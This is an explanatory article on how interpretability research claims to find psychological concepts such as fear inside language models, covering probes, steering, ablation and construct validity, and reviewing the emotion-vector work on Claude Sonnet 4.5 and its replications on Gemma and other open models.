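# Testing whether interpretability methods find psychological concepts inside language models

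## How researchers claim to find a concept inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the calculations that the trained network carries out. Interpretability research tries to recover those calculations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can divide a network into parts and then investigate what each part does, or they can start from a human concept and look for what corresponds to it in the network. Most reports that a model contains a representation of fear, extraversion or pain come from the second approach.

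Researchers who claim to have found a concept such as fear inside a language model usually take two steps. First, they feed the model texts that involve fear and texts that do not, compare the model's internal numbers on the two sets, and derive a candidate for its representation of fear. Then they push the internal numbers towards that candidate and check whether the output becomes more fearful. Both steps often work, but it is harder to tell what their success shows. Psychologists have faced a version of this problem with questionnaires since the 1950s, because even when a score rises and falls as expected, they still have to work out what it measures.

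### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list rather than replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the intermediate memory of a program.

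An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used Pythia-410M, a small model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each activation. A text of 100 tokens therefore produces 2,400 activations in the residual stream alone. Each activation is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and an activation extends further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. Most of the methods below assume this hypothesis, although some researchers argue that models represent concepts as circles, clusters or curved surfaces instead.

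### Finding a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Researchers collect texts that involve the concept and contrast texts that do not, record an activation h for each, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average h on concept texts) − (average h on contrast texts)

In an example from Wehner and colleagues, the concept texts for honesty instruct the model to be honest and the contrast texts instruct it to lie. Researchers at first used a single pair of prompts, subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's. They later found that larger sets give better directions.

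The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets. If the fear texts use the first person more often, or more often take place at night, v will point partly towards first-person narration or night-time settings. Wehner and colleagues therefore prefer matched pairs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. When a prompt offers answers A and B, researchers need to shuffle their order, or the direction may also encode the letter. Texts written by a language model are cheap and easy to adapt, but they can introduce that model's biases into the contrast.

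A linear probe reaches a direction by another route. It is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations, and it computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w·h (the dot product) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and b is a constant that shifts every score equally. Training picks w and b so that concept texts score high and contrast texts low, and the weights w then serve as the direction. Decodability is how well the score predicts the labels of texts outside the training set. A common measure of it is AUROC, the chance that a random concept text scores above a random contrast text: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only the ranking counts, so b makes no difference to it.

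Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without first choosing a concept to look for. An SAE is a second network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Wehner and colleagues point out that the concept researchers want may not appear among the features. They also cite a finding that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict how it affects the output.

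### Steering and removal

With a direction in hand, researchers can intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Removal, or ablation, deletes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. If v has length 1, the formula is

h ← h − (h·v)v

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the fear texts have an average activation of (3, 1) and the neutral texts an average of (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (1, 0). If a new text produces the activation h = (2, 1), its reading along v is 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. Steering with α = 3 changes h to (5, 1), and removing the component along v changes h to (0, 1).

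The second number stays at 1 throughout, so neither intervention changes any other concept it may represent. In a real model, the axes have no labels, and a direction for fear may partly overlap with the directions for several other concepts, so steering along it changes those concepts too. The steered value of 5 is also well above 3, the average for the fear texts. Strong steering can produce activations that ordinary text never would, and the model's behaviour under those activations may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary text.

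### Four claims that need different evidence

A paper that reports a fear direction may be making any of these claims:

- The concept can be read from the activations. Support for this is a score that predicts the labels of new texts, together with some reason to think that the probe did not supply the answer itself.
- Adding the direction changes behaviour. This takes a steering experiment and a comparison, since a large enough push in any direction will change something. Other directions of the same length should do less.
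- The model's ordinary behaviour depends on the direction. Here researchers have to take the information away, check that it has gone, and find that behaviour changes by more than it does when they delete random directions.
- The direction represents this concept and not a neighbour. Fear has to come apart from sadness, from general unpleasantness and from the word "afraid".

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. A probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, which is why Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steering experiments, which test whether pushing activations along a direction changes behaviour, from removal experiments, which test whether the model relies on that direction without that push. Steering can therefore succeed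 with a direction that the model does not ordinarily use.

### Control tasks: did the probe find the concept or learn it?

Researchers were worrying about what probes show before they began searching for emotions in models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers searched activations for parts of speech, semantic roles and even sentence length, and found much of what they looked for. But a flexible enough probe, with enough training data, can learn almost any labelling of the words it sees.

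In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to check whether a probe could be accurate just by memorising words. They studied probes for parts of speech in the language model ELMo. For the control task, they kept the same 45 tags but assigned one at random to each word in the vocabulary, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurred. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

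A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer did almost as well on the random tags (92.8%) as on the real ones (97.3%), a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real tags alone would not have distinguished the two probes. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to extract from the first layer.

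*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word one fixed tag, while a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy in the control task is pure memorisation, and the task hardly resembles language. The objection is fair, and it suggests designing the control around whatever shortcut the data offers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this. Its probes predict whether an activation from a written-out chain of reasoning will succeed when researchers copy it into another run of the model. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. The real probes outperform this control by an average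 of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Controls of this kind catch a probe that has memorised words or positions, but they don't catch one that has learned a neighbouring concept. A probe trained to detect fear can instead learn to detect unpleasantness without memorising anything, because unpleasantness is as real a pattern in frightening texts as fear is.

### Amnesic probing: does the model use what the probe reads?

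In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read from it. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, then projected out the directions the classifier used. They repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then used BERT's final step to predict words from the resulting activations.

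Deleting many directions damages the model regardless of what they contain, so the team also deleted equal numbers of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
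| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can identify the start of a phrase in BERT with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet deleting this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much the deletion hurt word prediction. In these runs, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, deleting the information about phrase starts lowered prediction accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. This result covers only one stage of the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

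The researchers also tested whether the deletion had removed more than the intended property. They gave the property back to the model as an explicit extra input and retrained the last step. Performance recovered fully for coarse part-of-speech tags. For labels for grammatical relations, which had taken 738 directions to erase, it recovered only to 74%, so the deletion had also removed other information.

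Many later studies leave out the repetition and delete only the direction that one probe found. Jiang shows how this goes wrong when a model stores the same quantity y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first copy. Removal leaves (0, y). The old probe can no longer read y, but a new one can read it from the second copy without loss. If the rest of the model uses the first copy, its behaviour collapses even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its behaviour doesn't change even though the model needs y.

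Jiang found this pattern in small models trained to track running quantities such as the nesting depth of brackets. After a single direction was deleted, a refitted probe regained its original accuracy in every case checked, yet one model still lost close to a third of its accuracy on the bracket task. Erasing the whole readable subspace reduced two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89%, while erasing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by under 3%. These are toy tasks, and even the full erasure removes only what a linear probe can find. But the same logic applies to any fear direction, so the size of the drop in fearful behaviour after removing that one direction doesn't settle whether the model needed the information. Refitting a probe is an easy way to check whether the experiment tested that.

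### Construct validity: is it this concept or a neighbour?

A direction can be easy to read, effective in steering and necessary for behaviour, and still be labelled with the wrong concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why being easy to read is not enough. Let T be 1 when a text involves fear and 0 when it does not, and let N be 1 when the text takes place at night and 0 when it does not. (Klein's own example uses opinions about service and food in restaurant reviews.) Night is a nuisance attribute here, meaning that it is distinct from the target concept but may occur together with it. The score T + 0.5N is 1 or 1.5 for every fear text and 0 or 0.5 for all the others. It therefore ranks every fear text above every other text, just as T does, and both scores have an AUROC of 1. But only T + 0.5N changes when a story's setting changes from day to night and the fear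 stays the same.

Psychologists call what is missing construct validity, which is how far the evidence supports interpreting a test as a measure of the named construct rather than of something else. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They were concerned with qualities such as anxiety, for which no single measurement counts as the true one.

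Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) This correlation can be used to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. But if someone offers it as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone else could reply that X might measure academic aspiration, since ambitious students would sweat too. So Cronbach and Meehl add that X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is. Average scores are highest for patients with anxiety states, followed by patients with reactive depression, people without a diagnosis, and those with psychopathic personalities. X has next to no correlation with social class, vocational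 aim or values, which makes it fairly safe to reject academic aspiration as the explanation.

The agreement with the anxiety scale and with the fraternity brothers is convergent evidence: different ways of measuring the same construct give matching results. The near-zero correlations are discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure does not respond to things the construct excludes. The order of the diagnostic groups is nomological evidence, because it is what a theory of anxiety predicts about other quantities. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs, which they say gives the construct its meaning. Psychologists who define a construct differently can therefore disagree about whether a new test measures it, even when they have the same data. For example, a psychologist who includes repressed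 hostility in aggressiveness can conclude that a test measures aggressiveness, while one who counts only open assault concludes that it does not.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, emphasise discriminant validation. They argue that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Their classic case is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, while its sense-of-humour subtest correlated 0.48 with a comprehension subtest from a test of mental alertness. These correlations gave little sign of a separate social intelligence.

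Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that every test score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. For example, ratings by the same person agree partly because the same person made them. They define reliability as agreement between very similar methods of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between very different ones. Much of the evidence for concepts in language models looks modest by this standard. When researchers fit a fear direction on stories from one generator and test it on more stories from the same generator, a high AUROC is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

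Li and colleagues apply the scheme to directions inside a model, and add causal evidence from steering and removal to the three kinds of evidence from psychology. For fear, convergent evidence would show that a direction derived from stories also works on dialogues or on bare descriptions of danger. Discriminant evidence would show that its reading does not rise for sadness, or for a dictionary entry that contains the word "afraid". A nomological test might check whether the reading rises as a threat comes closer and falls once escape is certain.

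### Why psychological concepts are useful and hard test cases

For grammar, researchers can use sentences that linguists have tagged, and they can count the depth of a bracket. But these labels describe the text, not the mechanism inside the model. Researchers have a ground truth about mechanisms only in special cases, such as the models Sharkey and colleagues mention whose weights someone wrote by hand or compiled from a known program. They have no such ground truth for fear. Annotators can agree that a passage is frightening, but an activation that tracks their labels might correspond to a character's fear, the reader's likely reaction, what the model will do next, or just the passage's subject matter.

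Psychology also provides theories and data for testing whether a concept has been found. Theories of fear cover its causes, its effects and how it differs from anger. Personality questionnaires have known correlations between their items, and norms from large numbers of people. Researchers therefore have many specific ways to show that a claim to have found extraversion in a model is wrong. They have fewer ways to do this for a label that someone gave to an SAE feature after reading its top examples.

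All of this material comes from humans, which is a problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews what happens when researchers give language models psychological tests designed for humans. Models have agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. In one set of moral dilemmas, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences. Items from standard personality inventories may also be in the training data, so a sensible pattern of answers could come from memory of the questionnaire.

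Better prompts would fix some of these problems, but Lin has a more basic objection. Validity applies to a particular interpretation of test scores, and a score could mean something different when the respondent is a model instead of a person. A model can endorse "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes experience of time, a lasting self and a body that a threat could harm, and nobody has established that current models have these. Lin proposes looking for computational analogs, which play the same role in theory as the human construct but may work through a different mechanism. This is a reasonable aim for work on directions, but researchers still have to decide which parts of the human theory an analog must keep. For example, someone who thinks bodily arousal is essential to fear will not accept a direction as an analog of fear just because it predicts cautious answers.

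Cronbach and Meehl thought that people could start measuring something without already knowing the correct values, and they used the thermometer as an example. People first trusted it because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. They came to trust it more than their own sensations because its readings were steadier and fitted laws about melting points and gas pressure. The case for a direction in a language model likewise starts with rough agreement with human labels.

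## Finding emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeating the work on Gemma

The most extensive search for emotions inside a language model so far comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words. They argue that each vector represents the general concept of an emotion, whether the emotion belongs to a character in a story, a user or the assistant. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. Their evidence comes partly from reading the vectors and partly from steering the model with them. This section covers the reading and other researchers' attempts to repeat it on other models.

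### From stories to vectors

The method is a difference of means with some extra steps. The team had Claude itself write paragraph-length stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, without naming the emotion. They combined 171 emotions with 100 topics and asked for 12 stories per combination, or 205,200 in total. To check the content, they read ten random stories for each of 30 emotions.

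They then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream activations. They averaged these within each story from the 50th token onward, because the emotion should be apparent by then. For each emotion, they averaged the results over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions.

The contrast texts for fear are therefore stories about other emotions. Anything that all the stories share, such as Claude's prose style, cancels out, and so does the topic, because every topic occurs equally often with every emotion. But if frightened characters in Claude's fiction usually have racing hearts, the fear vector will also represent racing hearts.

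The choice of baseline also affects how the vectors relate to one another. This is often measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Subtracting the average over emotions makes the 171 vectors add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosines, as joy and sadness do in Claude. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) found no negative cosine between opposite emotions in any of the small open models tested, and the lowest value for happy and sad was 0.322. Jeong subtracted the average over neutral texts instead, which leaves in every vector whatever emotional texts have in common. Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method does not transfer directly to small models, but the difference may come from the baseline rather than the size of the models.

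Sofroniew and colleagues also found that their vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They took the first components that together accounted for half the variance in the neutral activations, and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them.

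This cleaning step assumes that the directions that dominate neutral text have little to do with emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without it. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tried the step on two small Qwen models, using vectors from a dataset of comments people wrote and labelled. Cleaning made the vectors better at detecting emotions in new texts, but it did not consistently help them predict whether a text was positive or negative. The step may remove some useful information along with the noise.

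Finally, the team had to choose a layer. For most analyses they used one about two-thirds of the way through the model.

### Do the vectors respond to emotion in other texts?

Claude wrote the stories and the vectors came from Claude's activations, so the vectors might reflect only Claude's fiction. The team therefore computed the vectors' readings on a large collection of other documents, including web text and real conversations with chatbots. The passages with the highest readings illustrated the emotions the vectors were meant to represent. This shows that the vectors respond to more than the original stories, but the top passages alone don't show how often the readings are wrong.

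A direction could also separate stories by emotion without being connected to what the model writes. To check for this, the team multiplied each vector by the model's output matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The vectors are therefore connected to suitable output, but a direction that represented only the vocabulary of sadness would also pass this check.

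The remaining checks partly rule out the possibility that the vectors only track vocabulary. The team wrote twelve user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the message for "afraid", someone is trying to break into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. The team took the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and found that it generally had a high cosine similarity with the intended vector. However, the "loving" vector rose for all twelve messages, probably because the model was about to give a caring reply. Some messages also contain strong emotional language, such as "I want to scream" from the user whose colleague stole the credit and "I feel terrible" from the one who forgot a birthday.

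A better test keeps the wording nearly the same and changes a number. One prompt reads "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the readings changed as X went from a safe dose to a dangerous one. In a related prompt, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions at the number. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for 8,000 mg, and the gap was largest at the colon before the reply.

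Keywords can't explain this result, and neither can the user's mood, because the user is cheerful in both versions. The model has to combine a number with a drug and what it has learned about overdoses. But the test doesn't show that the direction represents fear, because a direction that represented danger, or the need for an urgent warning, would respond to the dose in the same way.

Other prompts tested whose emotion the vectors track. When the user's emotion differed from the one that would suit the reply, readings at the end of the user's message had almost no relation to readings at the colon (r = 0.11). Readings during the reply correlated much more strongly with those at the colon (r = 0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). When a user wrote about not feeling an emotion, the reading at the emotion word was still high in early layers but nearly zero in late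 layers. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion matters at the current point in the text, rather than a lasting mood of the assistant.

The team did look for a lasting mood, by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hide their feelings or talk about something else. On dialogues outside the training set, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. When they ran it on ordinary documents, the readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. The team suspects that the classifier had learned quirks of the training dialogues. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, it was reliable but not valid. The story-based vectors did better on the same kind of documents, and the classifier's poor result shows that they could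 have failed this check.

### Valence, arousal and families of emotions

Many psychologists describe emotions along two dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). Nervousness and depression are both unpleasant, for example, but nervousness has higher arousal. If the vectors represent emotions, similar emotions should have similar vectors, and the two dimensions should be visible in how the vectors are arranged.

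Sofroniew and colleagues applied PCA to the 171 vectors. The first component accounts for about 27% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for about 14% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. Psychologists had published human ratings for 45 of the words in 1977. The first component correlated 0.81 with the valence ratings and the second 0.66 with the arousal ratings.

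They also sorted the vectors into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. One group contained joy and excitement, another sadness and grief, and a third anger and hostility. The pattern of similarities among the vectors was fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

This looks like nomological evidence, since a theory of emotion predicts which emotions should be close together. It also points to a problem with neighbouring concepts, because if valence is the largest component, part of any fear vector is plain unpleasantness. Khan and colleagues could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% and 91% accuracy in their two models using only the readings on eight emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the geometry as a "sanity check", and expected that a much simpler model that only represents word meanings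 might produce a similar arrangement.

### Repeating the extraction on Gemma

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this work on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. Hollowell used the base version, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, so any emotion geometry in it must come from learning to predict text.

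Anthropic had not released the stories or the code, so Hollowell had the same version of Claude write 205,200 new stories from the original prompt and also generated 500 neutral dialogues. Layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B is about two-thirds of the way through the model's 46 layers. Hollowell kept every setting that the original paper disclosed and did not adjust the others to make the results agree.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B base |
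|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The gap in valence may be due to chance, because 45 words are a small sample. When Hollowell resampled the words, the 95% intervals were 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, and Claude's values fall within both.

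The emotion families also appeared in Gemma, but their membership partly depended on the random points from which k-means starts. Groupings from different starts agreed at 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Groups for joy, anger and fear appeared consistently and resembled Claude's, while other emotions moved between groups from one run to the next.

### Why Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated

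The arousal correlation matches the original almost exactly, but Hollowell does not count it as a replication. One of the paper's criteria is that an axis must stay in place when the set of emotions or the layer changes. Valence met this criterion, with a correlation that rose from around 0.5 in the early layers to a plateau of about 0.73.

Arousal's match with the second component depended on the choice of emotions and layer. The match disappeared when Hollowell ran PCA on only the 45 rated emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three draws, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. The correlation also changed sign between layers, even with a fixed convention for which end of the component counts as positive. It was 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and became steadily positive only from layer 27.

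When Hollowell used human ratings to find the best combination of several components, the correlation reached 0.89, so these results don't show that Gemma's vectors lack information about arousal. But the more specific claim that arousal is the second main dimension of the model's emotion space fails, because whether it is depends on which emotion words the researcher includes. Comparing the correlations of 0.67 and 0.66 doesn't reveal this dependence.

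### How much of the geometry exists before the first layer?

Before its first layer runs, a model looks up an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, for each token. The word "heart" has the same embedding in "her heart was racing" and "the heart of the city". Only the layers that follow can take context into account.

To build a baseline from this, Hollowell averaged each story's embeddings from the 50th token onward, then subtracted the overall average and cleaned the vectors as before. The resulting vectors depend only on which tokens occur in the stories and how often, not on their order.

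| Measure | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine between "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Match with the similarity table at layer 31 | 0.882 | 1 |

The last row compares two tables, each listing how similar every emotion is to every other. On this measure, the embeddings are about as close to layer 31 as the first twelve layers are (0.887 on average), so much of the emotion geometry exists before the first layer processes the text. This is probably because stories about being afraid and stories about being scared use many of the same words, and words with similar uses have similar embeddings.

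This weakens the geometry as evidence for an abstract representation of emotion. Close neighbours, emotion families and much of the valence axis would appear even if the vectors reflected only vocabulary. The baseline does not refute the abstract reading, because an abstract concept of fear should also lie close to panic and far from joy. But the case for abstraction then has to rest on tests that change the meaning while keeping the words the same, such as the Tylenol dose and the negated emotions. Those tests were run on Claude, and Hollowell did not repeat them.

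Arousal looks like the exception. Hollowell concludes that the network has to build it, but the evidence doesn't establish this, and the layers may only make arousal more prominent. The baseline tests only the second component for arousal, so it could miss arousal elsewhere in the embeddings. Hollowell cites earlier research that recovered human emotion ratings from fixed word vectors, in which valence was among the leading components but arousal was not. The cleaning step also exaggerates the rise in the arousal correlation, which goes from 0.18 to 0.67 with cleaning and from 0.28 to 0.62 without it.

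In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the baseline on six Gemma 2 models, with a base version and a version trained to follow instructions at each of three sizes. The embeddings gave similar results in all six, with valence correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 and arousal correlations of 0.12 to 0.18. Two-thirds of the way through the layers, the valence correlations were also similar across models (0.71 to 0.78), but the arousal correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.67.

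Part of that range comes from rounding. Two-thirds of the smallest model's 26 layers is 17.33, so Hollowell used layer 17, where the arousal correlation in the base version was 0.50. At layer 18 it was 0.66. That difference is almost as large as the one between the smallest and largest base models, so a claim that the arousal correlation grows with model size would depend on whether the layer number was rounded up or down.

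The follow-up also shows how easily vocabulary can look like a shared concept. Hollowell fitted a rotation to line up four-fifths of the emotion vectors from one model with their counterparts in another. The rotation then placed almost every remaining emotion closest to its counterpart, and it still worked when the two sets of vectors came from stories on different topics. But a baseline that only counted words did as well as the fitted maps, matching about 88% of the emotions across the same two sets of topics.

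### What the vectors respond to most strongly

Hollowell checked which token in 47,274 documents gave each of Gemma 2 27B's 171 emotion vectors its highest reading. One might expect an emotional word, but for 90 of the vectors (52.6%) it was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Hollowell calls this a minimum because the count treats every other word as meaningful without checking whether it fits the emotion. One patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

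Hollowell reports that random directions peaked on tokens of this kind 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in the same analysis. The emotion vectors therefore do better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

A vector can peak on a number and still have detected the emotion. Many of the numbers come from anonymised chats, where the peak might fall on the 1 in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". Earlier studies also found that models gather information about sentiment at punctuation marks and names. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that a highlighted token is where the model represents the emotion.

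The overlap between vectors is harder to dismiss. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit in the same document. Hollowell also listed the twenty strongest passages for each of sixteen fear-related vectors. These 320 entries contained only 72 different peaks, and many were about bodily symptoms. Hollowell describes the fear family in these passages as "a single racing-heart detector". The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" may differ slightly in direction, but their strongest responses give no evidence that they represent two concepts.

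The peak readings provide some evidence against the simplest keyword explanation. The emotion's name appeared in 148 of the top documents, but the reading peaked on it in only nine of them. An emotion word could still raise the reading at a later token, because the layers can carry information from one word to later ones.

Hollowell also tested Gemma on the twelve messages that do not name their emotion, the most direct check on unnamed emotions, but did not replicate the Claude result. Under the scoring rule chosen in advance, the intended vector did not rank first for any message. Some vectors had high readings on every message, which hid the differences between messages. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 for all twelve. Hollowell chose this correction only after the first test failed, and so treats the result as a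 clue rather than a finding. The test also used the end of the user's message, which was the less informative position in Claude.

### What the replication leaves open

Claude wrote the stories for both studies, so the replication shows only that another model arranges emotions in a similar way when it processes Claude's fiction, not that it represents emotion in general that way. Hollowell also tested natural text and found that readings along vectors with similar directions tend to rise and fall together (r = 0.907). But part of this agreement is automatic, because two nearly parallel directions will give similar readings on almost any text.

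Hollowell was also the only person to check the stories. Of the 300 sampled, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used its name. A second coder might have disagreed about similar emotions such as "troubled" and "upset", though probably not about joy or anger.

The replication includes no steering or removal experiments, so it gives no evidence that Gemma uses any of these directions when it writes. Gemma also differs from Claude in developer, architecture and training, so where the two results disagree, nobody can tell which difference is responsible.

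### How much depends on the stories and the settings

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested whether it matters which model writes the stories. They had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories about the 171 emotions, then extracted vectors from both models with both sets. At the best layer, valence correlated 0.72 to 0.83 with human ratings in all four combinations. The correlation for arousal depended on the stories, reaching at most 0.21 with those by Apertus and 0.41 to 0.45 with those by Gemma. Both models did better on arousal with Gemma's stories, so the difference can't be explained by each model handling its own writing best. Perhaps Gemma writes more vividly about intense emotions, but the team did not test this.

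These figures come from the layer with the highest correlation, which biases them upward. Valence also peaks at different depths in the two models. In Apertus, it was close to absent in the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, with the Apertus stories, it peaked at layer 13 of 42, fell to almost nothing by layer 18 and recovered only slightly by the end. A researcher who followed the two-thirds rule in that case would probably have found little sign of a valence axis.

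Larger changes in the material have larger effects. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions from three models that process both text and images, using three sets of stories and four sets of pictures. The pattern of similarities between the emotions depended more on the material than on the model. The median correlation between patterns was 0.95 when two models received the same material and 0.66 when one model received two different kinds of material.

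The comparison is limited because six emotions give only 15 pairs, and swapping stories for photographs is a much bigger change than swapping one author for another. One collection of face photographs also caused much of the strongest variation, because disgust fell unusually close to happiness in it. Still, the finding fits the results for the Gemma models, where agreement between models that process the same stories was weak evidence of a shared concept.

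Some evidence points away from dependence on the texts. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, compared activations from artificial sentences, made by rewriting neutral ones to express different emotions, with activations from eight human-written datasets. These included tweets, news headlines, Hindi stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The average position of each emotion was similar in the artificial and human texts, with mean cosines of 0.83 to 0.94. Single texts were much harder to classify. Probes that used only the emotion space from the artificial sentences reached average accuracies of 39% to 47%. The averages seem to carry over between kinds of text better than readings of individual passages do, and monitoring a model would require reading individual passages.

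The extraction settings can matter as much as the texts. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared two versions of a method that records a model's activations while it writes emotional stories. Both versions could be described as "vectors from generated stories", but they gave almost unrelated patterns of similarity between emotions, with correlations of 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B.

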